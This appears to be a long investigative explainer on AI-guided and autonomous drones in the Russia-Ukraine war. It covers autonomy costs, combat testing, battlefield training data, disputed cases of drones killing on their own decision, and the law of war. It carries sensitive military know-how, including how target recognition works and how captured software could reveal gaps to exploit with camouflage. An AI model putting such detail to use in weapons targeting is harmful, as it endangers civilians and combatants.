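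Full autonomy may be cheap for a bomber that returns and flies again, but it is expensive for an FPV drone that explodes on its first attack. The Meta Bureau contract covers about 16,000 licences at roughly $180 each, but most include only the basic operating system. Upgrading all the drones to full autonomy would cost another $10.4 million and bring the average to about $830 per drone.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law calls swarms "totally overhyped" and argues that it matters more to automate navigation, target selection and attack for all kinds of drones. His company sells that kind of autonomy, so he has an interest in the argument. But it has some support: by Fink's count, NORDA's terminal-guidance software had been used on more than 60,000 drones by May 2026, and each can benefit from it without other drones nearby.

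The last problem is how much one person can supervise. Human pilots struggle to operate more than five drones at once, Euromaidan Press reports. Software can take over the flying, but someone still has to check the targets. If a careful check takes ten seconds, ten targets take less than two minutes and 100 take almost 17, nearly as long as the flight the swarm was meant to make up for. Several people could share the checking, which would use up some of the manpower saved, or one operator could approve targets in batches with less attention to each.

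A swarm's mistakes are also harder to correct once an attack has begun. Kupriienko says a person can step in when something goes wrong with one drone, but with a swarm "intervention becomes impossible". The operators in the Journal's report could abort a mission, so he probably means that nobody can take over and fix each drone's errors in time. Asked whether one drone's mistake could set off a chain of wrong decisions in the others, he agreed that mistakes were possible. He said Swarmer tries to trace every error found in testing to its cause so that it doesn't happen again in combat.

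## Who builds and tests these systems, and is this a war of algorithms?

Companies can find some software errors on a test field, but much of the testing in this war happens at the front. NORDA Dynamics tested its software on a moving car in a field, but couldn't reproduce Russian jamming or the nets and decoys that Russian soldiers keep changing. The New York Times calls Ukraine a "live-fire test range" where manufacturers, investors, foreign engineers and frontline units develop weapons together, and *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) makes a similar comparison. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, said in June 2026 that "this is the place where you can understand whether your system works" (Hunder, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*).

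Testing in combat has an obvious cost. When a prototype fails, the soldiers who needed the strike don't get it.

### From combat trial to software update

The Bumblebee, a quadcopter that can finish an attack on its own once its pilot has locked it onto a target, was first used in combat while it still had a prototype's faults. Pilots told The New York Times that after its first 1,000 combat flights, they flew thousands more in 2025. The Khartiia Brigade, one of the units flying it, has a captain whose job is to integrate new technology.

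Early Bumblebees were hard to fly and useless at night. Serhii, a Khartiia pilot, later said both problems had eased, and by April 2026 soldiers in the Kharkiv region had a new model.

Manufacturers can also learn from combat footage. In March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said the ministry was giving corporate partners access to battlefield data to train their AI. The Insider reports that he expected this to help Eric Schmidt's company Perennial Autonomy, which makes the Bumblebee, improve its systems faster. It's unclear how much data the company was already collecting from its own drones.

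NORDA's updates are easier to follow. The company started in 2024 and spent much of that year testing a prototype of its terminal-guidance module, at first only on stationary objects. It then gave modules to cooperating FPV teams, which reported back. By summer 2025 it had reached the fifth version of its software, or roughly one every four months, and this version could chase moving targets. NORDA also kept a bulletin board of early hits, including artillery pieces, trucks, mobile radars and a tank.

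The columnist Vitalii Kiro claims a much faster pace, writing that Ukraine has cut the time it takes to adapt military technology from years to several weeks, according to Censor.NET's *Ukraine says "war of algorithms" and new era of combat AI have begun*. That is plausible for a small fix, such as a response to a new jamming frequency, but making a new capability reliable takes much longer. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Ukrainian developers began to focus on drones that recognise images in about mid-2023, and that in May 2025 a manufacturer who had tested them for almost two years still called the technology "raw".

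Russia learns from the same trials, because it can recover and study drones that crash without exploding. Its specialists took apart a damaged Bumblebee from the front, praised the quality of its electronics, noted its faults and predicted that it would be used in more ways.

### Who takes part

| Participant | What it gives | What it gets | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave1, the state's defence-technology cluster | Funding and official approval for new weapons | More products for the army to choose from | Euromaidan Press |
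| The defence ministry's innovation centre | Delta and a library of labelled footage | AI models trained on Russian targets | Euromaidan Press |
| The defence ministry's AI centre | Analysis of combat data and new command software | British funding | The Insider, Gatopoulos and Arhirova |
| Ukrainian firms | Drones, modules and software | State funding, investment and feedback from units | The New York Times |
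| Perennial Autonomy | Attack drones and interceptors | Combat trials and battlefield data | The Insider |
| Palantir | Software that combines data and helps plan strikes | A large testing ground for military AI | The Insider |
| Allied governments | Money and political support | Access to data and Ukrainian technology | Gatopoulos and Arhirova |

More than 300 AI developments are registered on Brave1's platform, according to The Odessa Journal's *From battlefield to algorithms*. If the 70 or so AI products in use at the front are all on that list, roughly a quarter of the registered products have reached regular use. Before he became defence minister, Fedorov announced a grant programme for battlefield AI but acknowledged that fully autonomous drones might be years away, RBC-Ukraine reports.

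The defence ministry's innovation centre built Delta. The ministry's separate AI centre, known as A1, dates from March 2026. Its tasks are to analyse combat data, forecast what Russian forces will do, and develop autonomous systems and command tools. Tsvok moved there from the government's top civilian AI post.

Palantir is an American data-analysis company whose clients include the CIA and the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, went to Kyiv in June 2022, and the company keeps a small team there to adapt its software to the front. The software combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors. Fedorov has said that Ukraine uses Palantir systems to analyse and plan strikes deep inside Russia. The Insider notes that he hasn't directly said the army uses Gotham, the company's best-known military product. A Russian Telegram channel has suggested that Gotham underlies PRISMA, the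 software Ukraine's military intelligence uses to plan long-range raids, but that seems to be a guess.

Schmidt supplies weapons as well as software. He ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and later chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board. He argues for large numbers of cheap drones that an army can afford to lose. His company's Hornet, a mid-range drone used against supply trucks, costs $10,000 to $11,000. The company also makes the Merops, an interceptor that uses AI to chase Shahed-type attack drones. During Fedorov's six months as minister, Ukraine's air force raised its interception rate for Shaheds from 83 to 91 percent, according to figures in The Insider, which cut the share that got through by nearly half. The Merops may have helped, but so did other interceptors and guns, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

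Britain is the clearest example of an allied government that both supports Ukraine's work and stands to gain from it. Its defence ministry helps fund the AI centre, and in May 2026 Ukraine was offering Britain its AI targeting technology, Litnarovych reports. Other allies are interested in Ukraine's software. That month the US Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, called Delta "absolutely incredible".

Fedorov appears in many of these announcements, but his office changed over time. In 2025 he was first deputy prime minister. B.T.'s *Ukraines forsvarsminister stopper efter regeringsrokade* (2026) reports that he became defence minister in January 2026. President Zelensky dismissed him on 15 July, according to Livingstone (2026), *Fedorov out as Ukraine's defense minister in major government shake-up*, and Yevhen Khmara had the job by 19 August, according to Clasen (2026), *Neuer ukrainischer Verteidigungsminister*.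 On 1 August, NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* called Fedorov both a former defence minister and a vice prime minister, but the second title was probably out of date. He was therefore a private citizen, or close to it, when he launched his "Army of Robots" in September.

Observers disagree about whether the work depends on Fedorov. An anonymous expert from the Conflict Intelligence Team, a group that tracks the war, told The Insider that many reforms had enough momentum to continue but that others relied on Fedorov's contacts and his talent for building teams. The analyst Kirill Mikhailov considers the change irreversible. The ministry opened its largest AI-training platform to Ukrainian companies in August, after Fedorov had left, which is an early sign in favour of Mikhailov's view.

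### The trade in data

That platform, Avengers Labs, contains about 5 million frames with tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones labelled by people. Most of the frames come from Delta. Companies that sign a licence can use them to train their own models to recognise similar objects from a drone. The ministry says such models can correct a drone's course after an operator marks a target, or find targets within a defined area using preset rules, Euromaidan Press reports.

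The five million labelled frames are a small part of what Ukraine has filmed. At 25 frames a second, they would make about 56 hours of video, or about 0.003 percent of the more than two million hours in the archive that Ukraine opened to allies in March. They probably come from many separate flights, which would make them more varied than 56 hours of continuous film. An AI developer for the National Guard who goes by Walrus told Euromaidan Press that labelling and cleaning data, along with training the model, are always the slowest and most expensive part of the work, and that good labels matter far more than a good model.

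The Brave1 Dataroom, which Brave1 created with Palantir, is narrower and mainly helps developers train AI to detect and intercept aerial targets. On 12 May 2026, after meeting Karp, Fedorov said that more than 100 companies were using it to train over 80 models, according to The Insider. The figure doesn't show how many of those models have gone into weapons.

Foreign companies can also join Avengers Labs if a check finds no ties to Russia, no business there or in the occupied territories, and no sanctions against them. It is less clear what they can see. Ritters writes that the portal opened in March gave allied governments and defence companies "direct access" to the footage. Fedorov promised in his announcement that partners could train models without direct access to sensitive information, while working with a large set of labelled photos and video. Both descriptions could be partly right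 if partners see selected pictures but not where or when a drone took them. The ministry could also run the training on its own computers and hand over only the finished model.

Battlefield data doesn't guarantee a good weapon. More than a dozen developers, drone makers and military insiders told Euromaidan Press that its quality varies widely. Another National Guard developer, who goes by Jack, said that detecting a distant Shahed and tracking a quadcopter 200 metres away are different problems that need separate training. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works in Ukraine, puts more weight on volume and credits his system's effectiveness partly to training on millions of videos.

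Still, Ukraine has training data that its allies lack. It keeps adding new pictures of real Russian equipment in a landscape that the fighting constantly changes, while Western developers often have to train their models on satellite images and mock-up targets.

### Security, profit and the spread of the technology

The main concern in Walrus is security, because training footage can reveal where a unit operates, how it fights and what it tries to hit. Restricted access and company checks are sensible and reduce the risk that someone sells or steals the footage, but they do not address the risk that Russia captures drones with trained software on board. Russia could use a captured drone to find out what the software fails to recognise, then camouflage its vehicles accordingly.

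Another problem is that foreign companies can profit from trials in which Ukrainian soldiers bear the risk. Hunder writes of foreign AI companies "hungry for combat data", and a company that improves its product in Ukraine can sell the result to any army that wants it. Fedorov replied that both sides win, because partners get real data and Ukraine gets autonomous systems sooner. Ukraine did need the help in 2025, when it was short of investment, computing power and people with AI experience, according to the Institute for the Study of War. It also has something to sell, since Karp himself considers its battlefield software a unique export product.

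Whether the exchange is fair depends on the terms. Euromaidan Press reports that companies sign licences for Avengers Labs but gives no price and doesn't explain who owns a model trained on Ukrainian footage. A minister who may later work with a supplier also has a reason to be generous to it. Right after Fedorov lost his post, Karp invited him to take part in a joint project, though Fedorov chose to stay in Ukraine. Ukraine could also come to depend on foreign software that its owner can switch off, as Russia discovered with Starlink in February.

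The spread of the technology may be the hardest of these problems to control. The New York Times warns that many of the Ukrainian systems are cheap, run on ordinary small computers and could be copied by talented programmers anywhere. Software that follows a truck can also follow a civilian bus. "I think we created the monster," said Nazar Bigun, a physicist who co-founded NORDA and writes its attack software.

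Bigun keeps working because he thinks Ukraine's survival depends on it. He often visits a military cemetery in Lviv, where the graves of friends remind him, he said, of "the price we pay". Another argument for building these weapons is that Russia would build them anyway. Conflict Armament Research, a private group that investigates arms, has found AI-enhanced systems in downed Russian drones. This is a good reason for Ukraine not to stop alone, but it doesn't address what happens when armed groups elsewhere adopt the same methods. Vetting the companies that use Avengers Labs protects Ukraine's pictures of Russian tanks, but it wouldn't stop someone who wanted to attack buses, because they would need only pictures of buses.

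### Who calls it a war of algorithms?

Several writers have called the conflict a war of algorithms, or something close to it. In *The Rush for AI-Enabled Drones on Ukrainian Battlefields* (December 2024), Kirichenko wrote that AI was gradually turning the war into "a battle of algorithms". Kiro made the boldest claim, in a column for the website Ukranews headlined "The drone war is over. The war of algorithms begins". An analysis by Can Kasapoğlu of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, describes a battle "fought at machine speed and dictated by algorithms". Engelsberg Ideas' *The first algorithmic war* (November 2026) used similar language to recommend *War of the Machines*, a book by four authors who had followed the changes in Ukraine.

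Kiro argues, more cautiously than his headline suggests, that the main technological advantage is gradually moving from hardware to software. Both armies have huge numbers of similar drones, so it increasingly matters whether a drone can find its way under jamming, recognise a camouflaged gun and get an update when the enemy changes tactics. If he is right, Ukraine's footage and the close contact between its soldiers and programmers would be worth more than a larger factory. Kiro also names a shortage of specialists in military AI and robotics as a weakness.

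Tsvok expects AI systems to merge into one network that recommends decisions at every level, from frontline units to strategic command. If the war continues, he told Reuters, this would lead to a "war of operating systems" with Russia in three to five years, though he is perhaps the official with the most reason to say it has already begun. The side whose system had more data and analyzed it better would have the advantage, Hunder reports.

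### How well does the thesis hold up?

"War of algorithms" was a poor description of the fighting in 2025. The Institute for the Study of War concluded that June that neither side had used AI drones at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer said that the cameras on FPV drones couldn't recognise a target 500 metres away and that crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough for the software to help. Russia had similar trouble. Footage from January 2024 shows one of its Lancet drones locking onto an armoured vehicle and then swerving into debris. Both armies put more effort into fibre-optic drones, whose cables were their main defence against jamming.

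At the end of that year, drones under full human control still caused most battlefield wounds, and engineers found AI-enhanced weapons brittle. Khartiia's technology captain compared progress to climbing the stairs of the Empire State Building: "we are inside the building but only on the first floor". In September 2025 Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, said that the percentage of drones reaching their targets was constantly falling, Euromaidan Press reports. The decline shows why Ukraine wanted better software and that it didn't yet have enough of it.

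Kiro's thesis fits other parts of the war better. CSIS reported in March 2025 that AI had replaced 99 percent of human labour in extracting intelligence from sound and text. The figure is suspiciously neat, but if it's roughly right, software was doing most of this work long before it did much of the shooting. Long-range raids may come closest to a literal contest of algorithms. Ukraine's PRISMA analyses where earlier drones were shot down and which areas Russian radar covers, then compares thousands of possible routes. A senior Ukrainian air-defence commander told Reuters in April 2026 that Russia was increasingly using AI to plan its own attacks on cities.

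Ukraine says the number of strikes using AI rose tenfold during 2026, according to InternetUA's *Artificial intelligence is changing modern warfare* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. The summary also reports that some stages between detection and attack now take less than two minutes. The tenfold figure is hard to interpret without a starting point. If the total number of strikes stayed the same, the share using AI could have risen from 1 percent in 2025 to 10 percent, or from 8 percent to 80 percent.

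The clearest progress came in mid-range drones, which, according to The Strategist, now hit Russian supplies well behind the front. This fits the manufacturer's 2025 finding that terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones but disappointed on quadcopters. The institute's June 2025 verdict was right at the time but is now too pessimistic for this class of weapon. In June 2026 Colonel Reisner, a military analyst, described AI as an evolutionary step, which seems about right, and said it was opening a new phase of the war, according to Niemeyer (2026), in *Mit KI erleben wir einen Evolutionsschritt im Krieg*.

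At close range, people still do most of the flying. The Kyiv Independent reports that small drones now cause around 80 percent of battlefield casualties, but that figure includes both hand-flown and AI-guided drones. Hunder wrote in June that pilots still flew most drones. In September, UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) reported that AI couldn't yet fully replace the operator. Each side launches thousands of drones a day, so the drone war is plainly not over, contrary to Kiro's headline.

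Whether this is a war of algorithms also depends on Russia's progress. Early in 2026 analysts told Euromaidan Press that Russia was behind in organising its data and had only a patchwork of systems, mostly for senior commanders. It had also relied heavily on Western servers and now needed its own cloud storage or help from a partner such as China. If Russia catches up, Ukraine will gain less of an advantage from its software, even though both armies will use more AI.

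The army already verifies hits in Delta, and it could settle much of this argument by publishing how many came from drones that software guided at the end of their flight.

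## Have weapons in this war already killed on their own decision?

Some weapons in this war have probably killed on their own decision, but no public evidence proves that software picked out a particular person and killed them. The most direct claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who told New Scientist about a Ukrainian test in mid-2024. In his account, published in June 2026, a crew sent ten quadcopters to an area near the front and switched them to a "Terminator mode", in which they attacked whatever their software found. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that at least two soldiers died, and quotes Kokhanovskyy on what happens inside the area the crew has picked: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

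### The 2024 test

If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, these were autonomous weapons under both the Red Cross and the American definitions, because software chose what to attack within an area and time that people had set.

The direct observations are much more limited. Drones with human pilots flew over the area afterwards and found dead Russian soldiers. The claim that the ten quadcopters killed them is an inference. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut, where artillery, mines or ordinary FPV drones could also have killed them. A crew that had seen the same men alive a few minutes earlier would have had good grounds for the inference, but no video of the attack is public.

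The deaths don't prove that the software chose the men, because ten explosions in one field might kill two people even if the software recognised nobody and steered the drones into bushes or abandoned equipment. To judge whether it chose them, one would need to know what the other drones hit.

The whole story comes from one man who makes drones, and the two-year delay makes it harder to check. He has a commercial reason to describe a deadly and advanced product, though admitting to a weapon that kills everything in an area could also scare off some buyers. Neither the missing video nor the delay is suspicious in itself, because a quadcopter that explodes destroys any recording on board and armies normally keep weapons tests secret.

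With the technology of 2024, a crude version of this weapon is plausible, but a reliable one is unlikely. NORDA's terminal guidance was still a prototype that year, and drones that recognise images were unreliable even in 2025. However, a drone that attacks anything resembling a soldier doesn't need to be accurate if its crew is sure that no civilians or Ukrainian troops are nearby. The test also doesn't contradict The New York Times' finding that no publicly known drone automated every step by the end of 2025, because the test wasn't publicly known then.

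Other writers soon treated the story as more certain than it was, though they all relied on Kokhanovskyy's account. *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), another AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, called it the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat. In July Semafor wrote that fully autonomous weapons were "already in use" and gave the test as its example, though it kept the word "reportedly" for the deaths. In August Small Wars Journal still wrote "if confirmed". By November Castellanos-Jankiewicz was stating as fact that such machines had killed soldiers in eastern Ukraine.

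### Do autonomous weapons kill every day?

Some writers make the much broader claim that AI weapons already kill people routinely. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, opens by saying that AI is "already killing people" because armies increasingly use it to direct weapons "with minimal human oversight". That standard covers far more than weapons that choose their own targets. It could include attacks that a person approves, even if only after a second or two, as when the Ukrainian duty officer accepts a red frame around a soldier and enters the coordinates in Delta.

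In a 2026 Straits Times column, *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine*, Cory Alpert writes that Ukraine used "autonomous Hornet drones" in June to hit supply routes around Mariupol, and that they locked onto targets and struck "without human intervention". Locking onto a target isn't the same as choosing it, however, and RSIS, the Singapore school, describes drones of this class as homing in semi-autonomously. If "autonomous" were the right label, autonomous attacks would be a daily event, because RSIS reports 130 strikes by mid-range drones on Russian logistics vehicles in May, or about four a day.

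The word "daily" may come from The New York Times, which reported at the end of 2025 that drones with "newly developed autonomous features" were in daily combat use. The features it listed included taking off without a pilot, navigating to the area of an attack, recognising a target and chasing it. The article called these weapons semi-autonomous, and dropping the word "features" replaces a well-supported statement with a much more dramatic one.

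Other reports say that the threshold hasn't been crossed. On 25 August 2026 Euronews (2026) wrote that there had been "no confirmed use" of fully autonomous weapons. AP (2026) specified the same day that the UN and the Red Cross hadn't confirmed any use on the battlefield. The lack of confirmation isn't evidence that nobody has used the weapons. Two weeks later Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, voiced alarm at reports that fully autonomous drones were killing people in Ukraine, according to AFP. President Zelensky seems to think the change is still to come. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports his warning that AI might begin to take the lead in combat decisions as early as 2027.

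These writers can disagree so widely partly because governments have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, as the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) points out in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The office cites landmines as an old example of weapons with rudimentary autonomous functions. If mines count, which is a fair reading of the Red Cross definition, autonomous weapons have been killing people without AI since the first days of the invasion. Most people who ask about killer robots don't mean mines, though.

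Autonomous killing is routine only if the term includes mines, or drones whose targets people have chosen. No source shows AI weapons choosing and killing people every day. Jacobin's worry about weak oversight is still reasonable, because an operator who approves whatever the software highlights may have little more influence over the result than an absent one. Anna Nadibaidze, a researcher in international politics quoted in Al Jazeera's *What Do Ukraine's Robot Soldiers Mean For The Future Of Warfare*, wants more debate about semi-autonomous weapons, in which humans are "so-called in the loop".

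### Russia's V2U

The V2U is a Russian attack drone that appears to have no link to an operator. Ukrainian forces intercepted one near Pokrovsk in October 2025, according to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*. Technical analysis of captured V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run recognition and decision software, but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drone, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

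CSIS also reports that in combat, V2Us fly where jamming is heavy, select targets independently and use visual markings to coordinate in groups. In May 2025, a Ukrainian expert reported six Russian drones with coloured wings, which fit this description. If they were V2Us, Russia had been flying them for at least five months before the interception near Pokrovsk.

The firmest part of this evidence is the lack of a link, which meant that nobody could steer the drone by radio or call it back once it was on its way. Target selection is harder to observe. Someone on the ground who saw a V2U circle and then dive at a truck couldn't tell whether the software had picked the truck or planners had loaded its picture and position before launch. A V2U that ignored a car and a tractor before hitting a tank would be better evidence that the software chose the target, especially if the tank had only just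 arrived.

CSIS writes that the V2U "suggests" a move "toward fully autonomous" systems. Frontliner goes further, saying that swarms of autonomous drones now carry out strikes without human involvement. It also says the V2U can coordinate "dozens" of drones, compared with the six in the May report. Shevchuk's *Artificial intelligence is already on the front lines* quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist who examined an intercepted Russian AI drone, as calling the technology "our future threat".

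A Russian drone with AI on board may still be controlled by an operator. Frontliner reports that in June 2025 Ukraine confirmed a Shahed with a camera, an AI module and a radio control system, so an operator could have picked its target. The V2U's lack of a radio link is therefore stronger evidence of autonomy than its onboard computer.

If Russia has used V2Us against soldiers as CSIS describes, one has quite likely killed somebody. But the evidence is about how the drone works and doesn't connect it to a particular death.

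### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented deaths involve a different Russian drone, the Molniya, which is small and looks like a model aeroplane. On 6 July 2026 one flew towards a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two others, according to Kramer's New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). The other two were men aged 41 and 48, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026).

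Ukrainian experts and officials think the attack worked like this:

1. Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to that gas station.
2. The drone compared its camera picture with stored images of the ground to stay on course.
3. Near the station, its software looked for an object that it had been trained to recognise, most likely a propane tank.
4. It then attacked the object with no pilot involved.

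Several clues point this way. According to Meduza, the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The Molniyas had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. They also carried the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer's contents were unencrypted, so investigators could view the terrain images. They say they could also read code that showed which kinds of target the drone would attack.

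Outsiders have confirmed only some of this. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other Molniyas that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from the reporters' photographs that the computers were its products. The company said it sells them to students, developers and startups, but not in Russia, where buyers can get them through resellers. Kramer writes that a forensic team examined wreckage from the deadly strike, but Meduza notes that this wreckage doesn't appear in the article. The account of the code, which matters most, comes from Ukrainian officials.

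Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS in Washington, calls the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. She told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. It is easier to show that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI than to establish what the software did in the last seconds on 6 July.

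Even if the Ukrainian account is entirely correct, the software probably didn't decide to kill Bubynets. It was looking for a tank, but the weapon hit a wall. The weapon may have recognised a tank and failed to reach it, or crashed before it recognised anything. In the second case, a navigation error killed three people after Russian operators had chosen to attack a gas station in a city.

Ukrainian experts describe the drone differently. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said that "machines are making decisions to strike" and compared the future to a *Terminator* film. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, gave a description that fits the evidence better. He called the drone "a preprogrammed tool" that had learned in virtual reality to track specific objects.

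The drone is harder to classify. A Russian planner could say that the gas station was the target and the tank only the aim point, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. But if the software could attack any object that matched its training, the planner couldn't know exactly what it would hit. "Autonomous" is then the better label, though the drone could only choose a target within one gas station and wasn't searching the city for people.

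Such drones appeal to Russia because they need no pilots, whom both armies hunt, and can be more accurate than a weapon that flies to fixed coordinates. Ukraine says Russia has been testing them in Zaporizhzhia since May. Besides gas stations, the drones have targeted military recruitment centres.

### What has Ukraine tested since 2024?

Mykhailo Fedorov has given the clearest admission that Ukraine has tried something similar. Two weeks after losing his job as defence minister, he said that a Ukrainian drone that chooses its own targets, with no radio connection to a pilot, had flown test strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea. The drone had not gone into mass production, according to *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026). Meduza reported in August that no deaths from these strikes were known.

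Fedorov's statement is better evidence than Kokhanovskyy's that Ukraine has sent target-choosing drones on real attacks, because he was in a position to know and was describing recent tests rather than one from two years earlier. This is true even though he may have had an interest in the weapon, which he named among the projects he might join in the private sector. His statement is not evidence that the drones have killed anyone.

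Reports from the autumn are vaguer. In September InternetUA, summarising the Financial Times, wrote that Ukrainian drones could recognise dozens of categories of military object. The operator sets "parameters" before launch, and the system then helps to find and classify targets. As in X-Drone's oil tank example, which type of drone this is depends on how specific those parameters are. The summary doesn't make clear who gives final approval.

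Martyshchenko and Kuzakov's October article for Radio Svoboda leaves the same question open, despite its headline about strikes "already without an operator". The speaker it quotes says the person at the screen may not even see the target that the AI has marked. If the drone waits for that person's approval, a human still makes the decision, at least on paper; otherwise, the software does.

Soldiers may also use "without an operator" to mean only that nobody is steering at the end, as with the Bumblebee drone. LB.ua reports that AI helps the Bumblebee tell a particular target from others, but a pilot can still choose which one to hit. The New York Times found in 2025 that some semi-autonomous weapons could identify targets by themselves at the end of a flight. Such weapons kill on their own decision only if they then attack without permission.

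### Who decides in each system?

| System | Who chooses the area? | Who picks the target? | Who approves the strike? | Can a person stop it? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed ground robot | Operator | Operator, with software alerts | Operator | Yes, while the link works | Remote-controlled |
| Marked-target drone | Pilot | Pilot, with a cursor | Pilot | Until the link breaks | Semi-autonomous |
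| Bumblebee | Pilot and navigator | Pilot, helped by software highlights | Pilot | Until the link breaks | Semi-autonomous |
| Ukraine's 2024 test drones | Crew | Software, says the drone maker | Nobody | Not reported | Autonomous, if the account is true |
| V2U | Planners, presumably | Software, says the Ukrainian analysis | Nobody | No | Probably autonomous |
| AI-equipped Molniya | Planners | Software, within the chosen site | Nobody | No | Probably autonomous |
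| Newest Ukrainian drones, autumn 2026 | Operator | Software may find it | Unclear | Unclear | Depends on the settings |

"Nobody" in the approval column means that nobody approved the particular target. In every row, people still decided to launch the weapon and chose where to send it.

The first three rows are fairly well supported, because reporters have watched operators use these weapons or heard them describe how they use them. The possible exception is a gun turret that fires on drones by itself, which Andrii Hrytseniuk of Brave1 seemed to confirm, though it wouldn't choose people as targets.

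The 2024 drones most clearly fit the definitions of an autonomous weapon, but the evidence about them is the weakest. It is stronger for the V2U and the Molniya because Ukrainian investigators have had hardware to examine. Their findings support fairly confident conclusions about what these drones could do, but less confident ones about what happened in any particular attack.

A weapon's type depends on who chose the target, not on whether a person can stop the attack. A Bumblebee that has lost its signal is as hard to recall as a V2U, but it is semi-autonomous because its pilot picked the building. A drone that chose its own target would be autonomous even if an officer watched the whole flight and could abort the attack at any time. Still, the ability to abort may matter more than the classification to people near the target.

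A software update could also change the Bumblebee row without changing the drone's appearance. The drone would be autonomous if the update let its software select one of the targets it highlights.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

According to Al Jazeera, a United Nations report suggested that Kargu-2 drones, a Turkish loitering munition, had identified and attacked fighters in Libya in 2020 in a fully autonomous mode. If so, the Ukrainian test four years later was not the first attack of its kind. Small Wars Journal says the Ukrainian case would be the first "publicly reported" use against people in combat, but that overlooks the Libyan report. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says the Ukrainian test was "probably" the first time autonomous drones killed humans.

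The UN experts wrote that the drones in Libya could attack without a data connection to an operator, but didn't document any case of a Kargu-2 choosing its own target and killing someone. The manufacturer, STM, said an operator had to approve an attack. The drone can also fly under human control, so finding one on the battlefield doesn't show which mode it was in.

The UN panel that made the claim about Libya had no product to sell, but it also had no witness who said he had switched the drones to autonomous mode. In Ukraine, a drone maker describes the mode plainly, but no outside body has examined the drones or the site. Several years of argument haven't settled what the Kargu-2 did in Libya, and the 2024 test in Ukraine could easily remain unsettled too.

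### Why can outsiders rarely tell?

A video from above of a drone diving at a truck and exploding would look much the same whether a pilot steered the drone all the way, or marked the truck and let software steer the rest of the way. It would also look much the same if a planner had given the drone the truck's position before launch, or if the software had found the truck by itself.

Wreckage can rule out some of these possibilities, but each clue has limits:

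| Clue | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna | Nobody steered the drone by radio | A pilot may have used a fibre-optic cable, or planners may have fixed the target in advance |
| No radio signals | Nobody was receiving its video by radio | The same two possibilities |
| Camera and computer | The drone could process pictures | It may have used them only to navigate or follow a marked target |
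| Target types in the code | The software could look for those objects | It may not have found one on this flight |
| Record of the flight | What the software recognised and attacked | Whether the record is complete and genuine |

The Molniya investigators had the first four clues, which together are good evidence that Russia built the drone to choose among objects. They haven't published a record of what the software recognised on 6 July.

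Weapons that work also destroy much of this evidence. The two Molniyas that reporters saw were intact because they hadn't exploded, so they hadn't killed anyone. When a drone does kill, investigators often have to reason from fragments and from similar drones that failed. That is reasonable if all the drones ran the same software, but an army is likely to try different versions during a test campaign.

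Mode settings also make it hard to establish whether a drone chose its own target. An operator can set the same drone either to attack a marked target or to pick one itself, and after the attack, the only record of that setting may be the operator's memory or a file on a destroyed computer.

The side that launched the drone knows whether it attacked autonomously, but has reasons to keep quiet or exaggerate. A company may want to advertise autonomy, while a government that expects criticism may prefer to say that a human was in charge. The enemy usually ends up with the wreckage, and has its own reasons to conceal or exaggerate what it finds. Evidence about Russia's autonomous drones therefore comes mostly from Ukraine, which is testing similar weapons. Russian specialists have already taken apart a Bumblebee and could examine whatever fell in Crimea, but outsiders would have just as much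 reason to be wary of their findings.

Ukraine could make its case much stronger by letting an independent laboratory copy the software from the two intact Molniyas. Researchers could then test the software on pictures of gas stations, trucks and people and record what it tries to attack. The results wouldn't show exactly what happened on 6 July, but others could repeat the test instead of relying on the officials' description of the code.

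## How much human control do law and ethics require?

The law of war requires the people who plan, order or carry out an attack to check what they are about to hit and to limit the harm to civilians. It doesn't explicitly require a person to approve every attack. Lawyers disagree about whether people can meet these duties when they use a weapon that picks its own targets. States have discussed new rules at the UN for 12 years, and in November 2026 they put off the decision again.

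### A civilian beside the truck

Most of the existing rules are in Additional Protocol I, a treaty that also protects soldiers who surrender. Attackers may aim only at soldiers and military objects, so they must distinguish these from civilians and civilian property. They must not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Their precautions must include doing everything feasible to verify the target, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive. Before a state adopts a new weapon, it must review whether international law would forbid using it in some or all circumstances.

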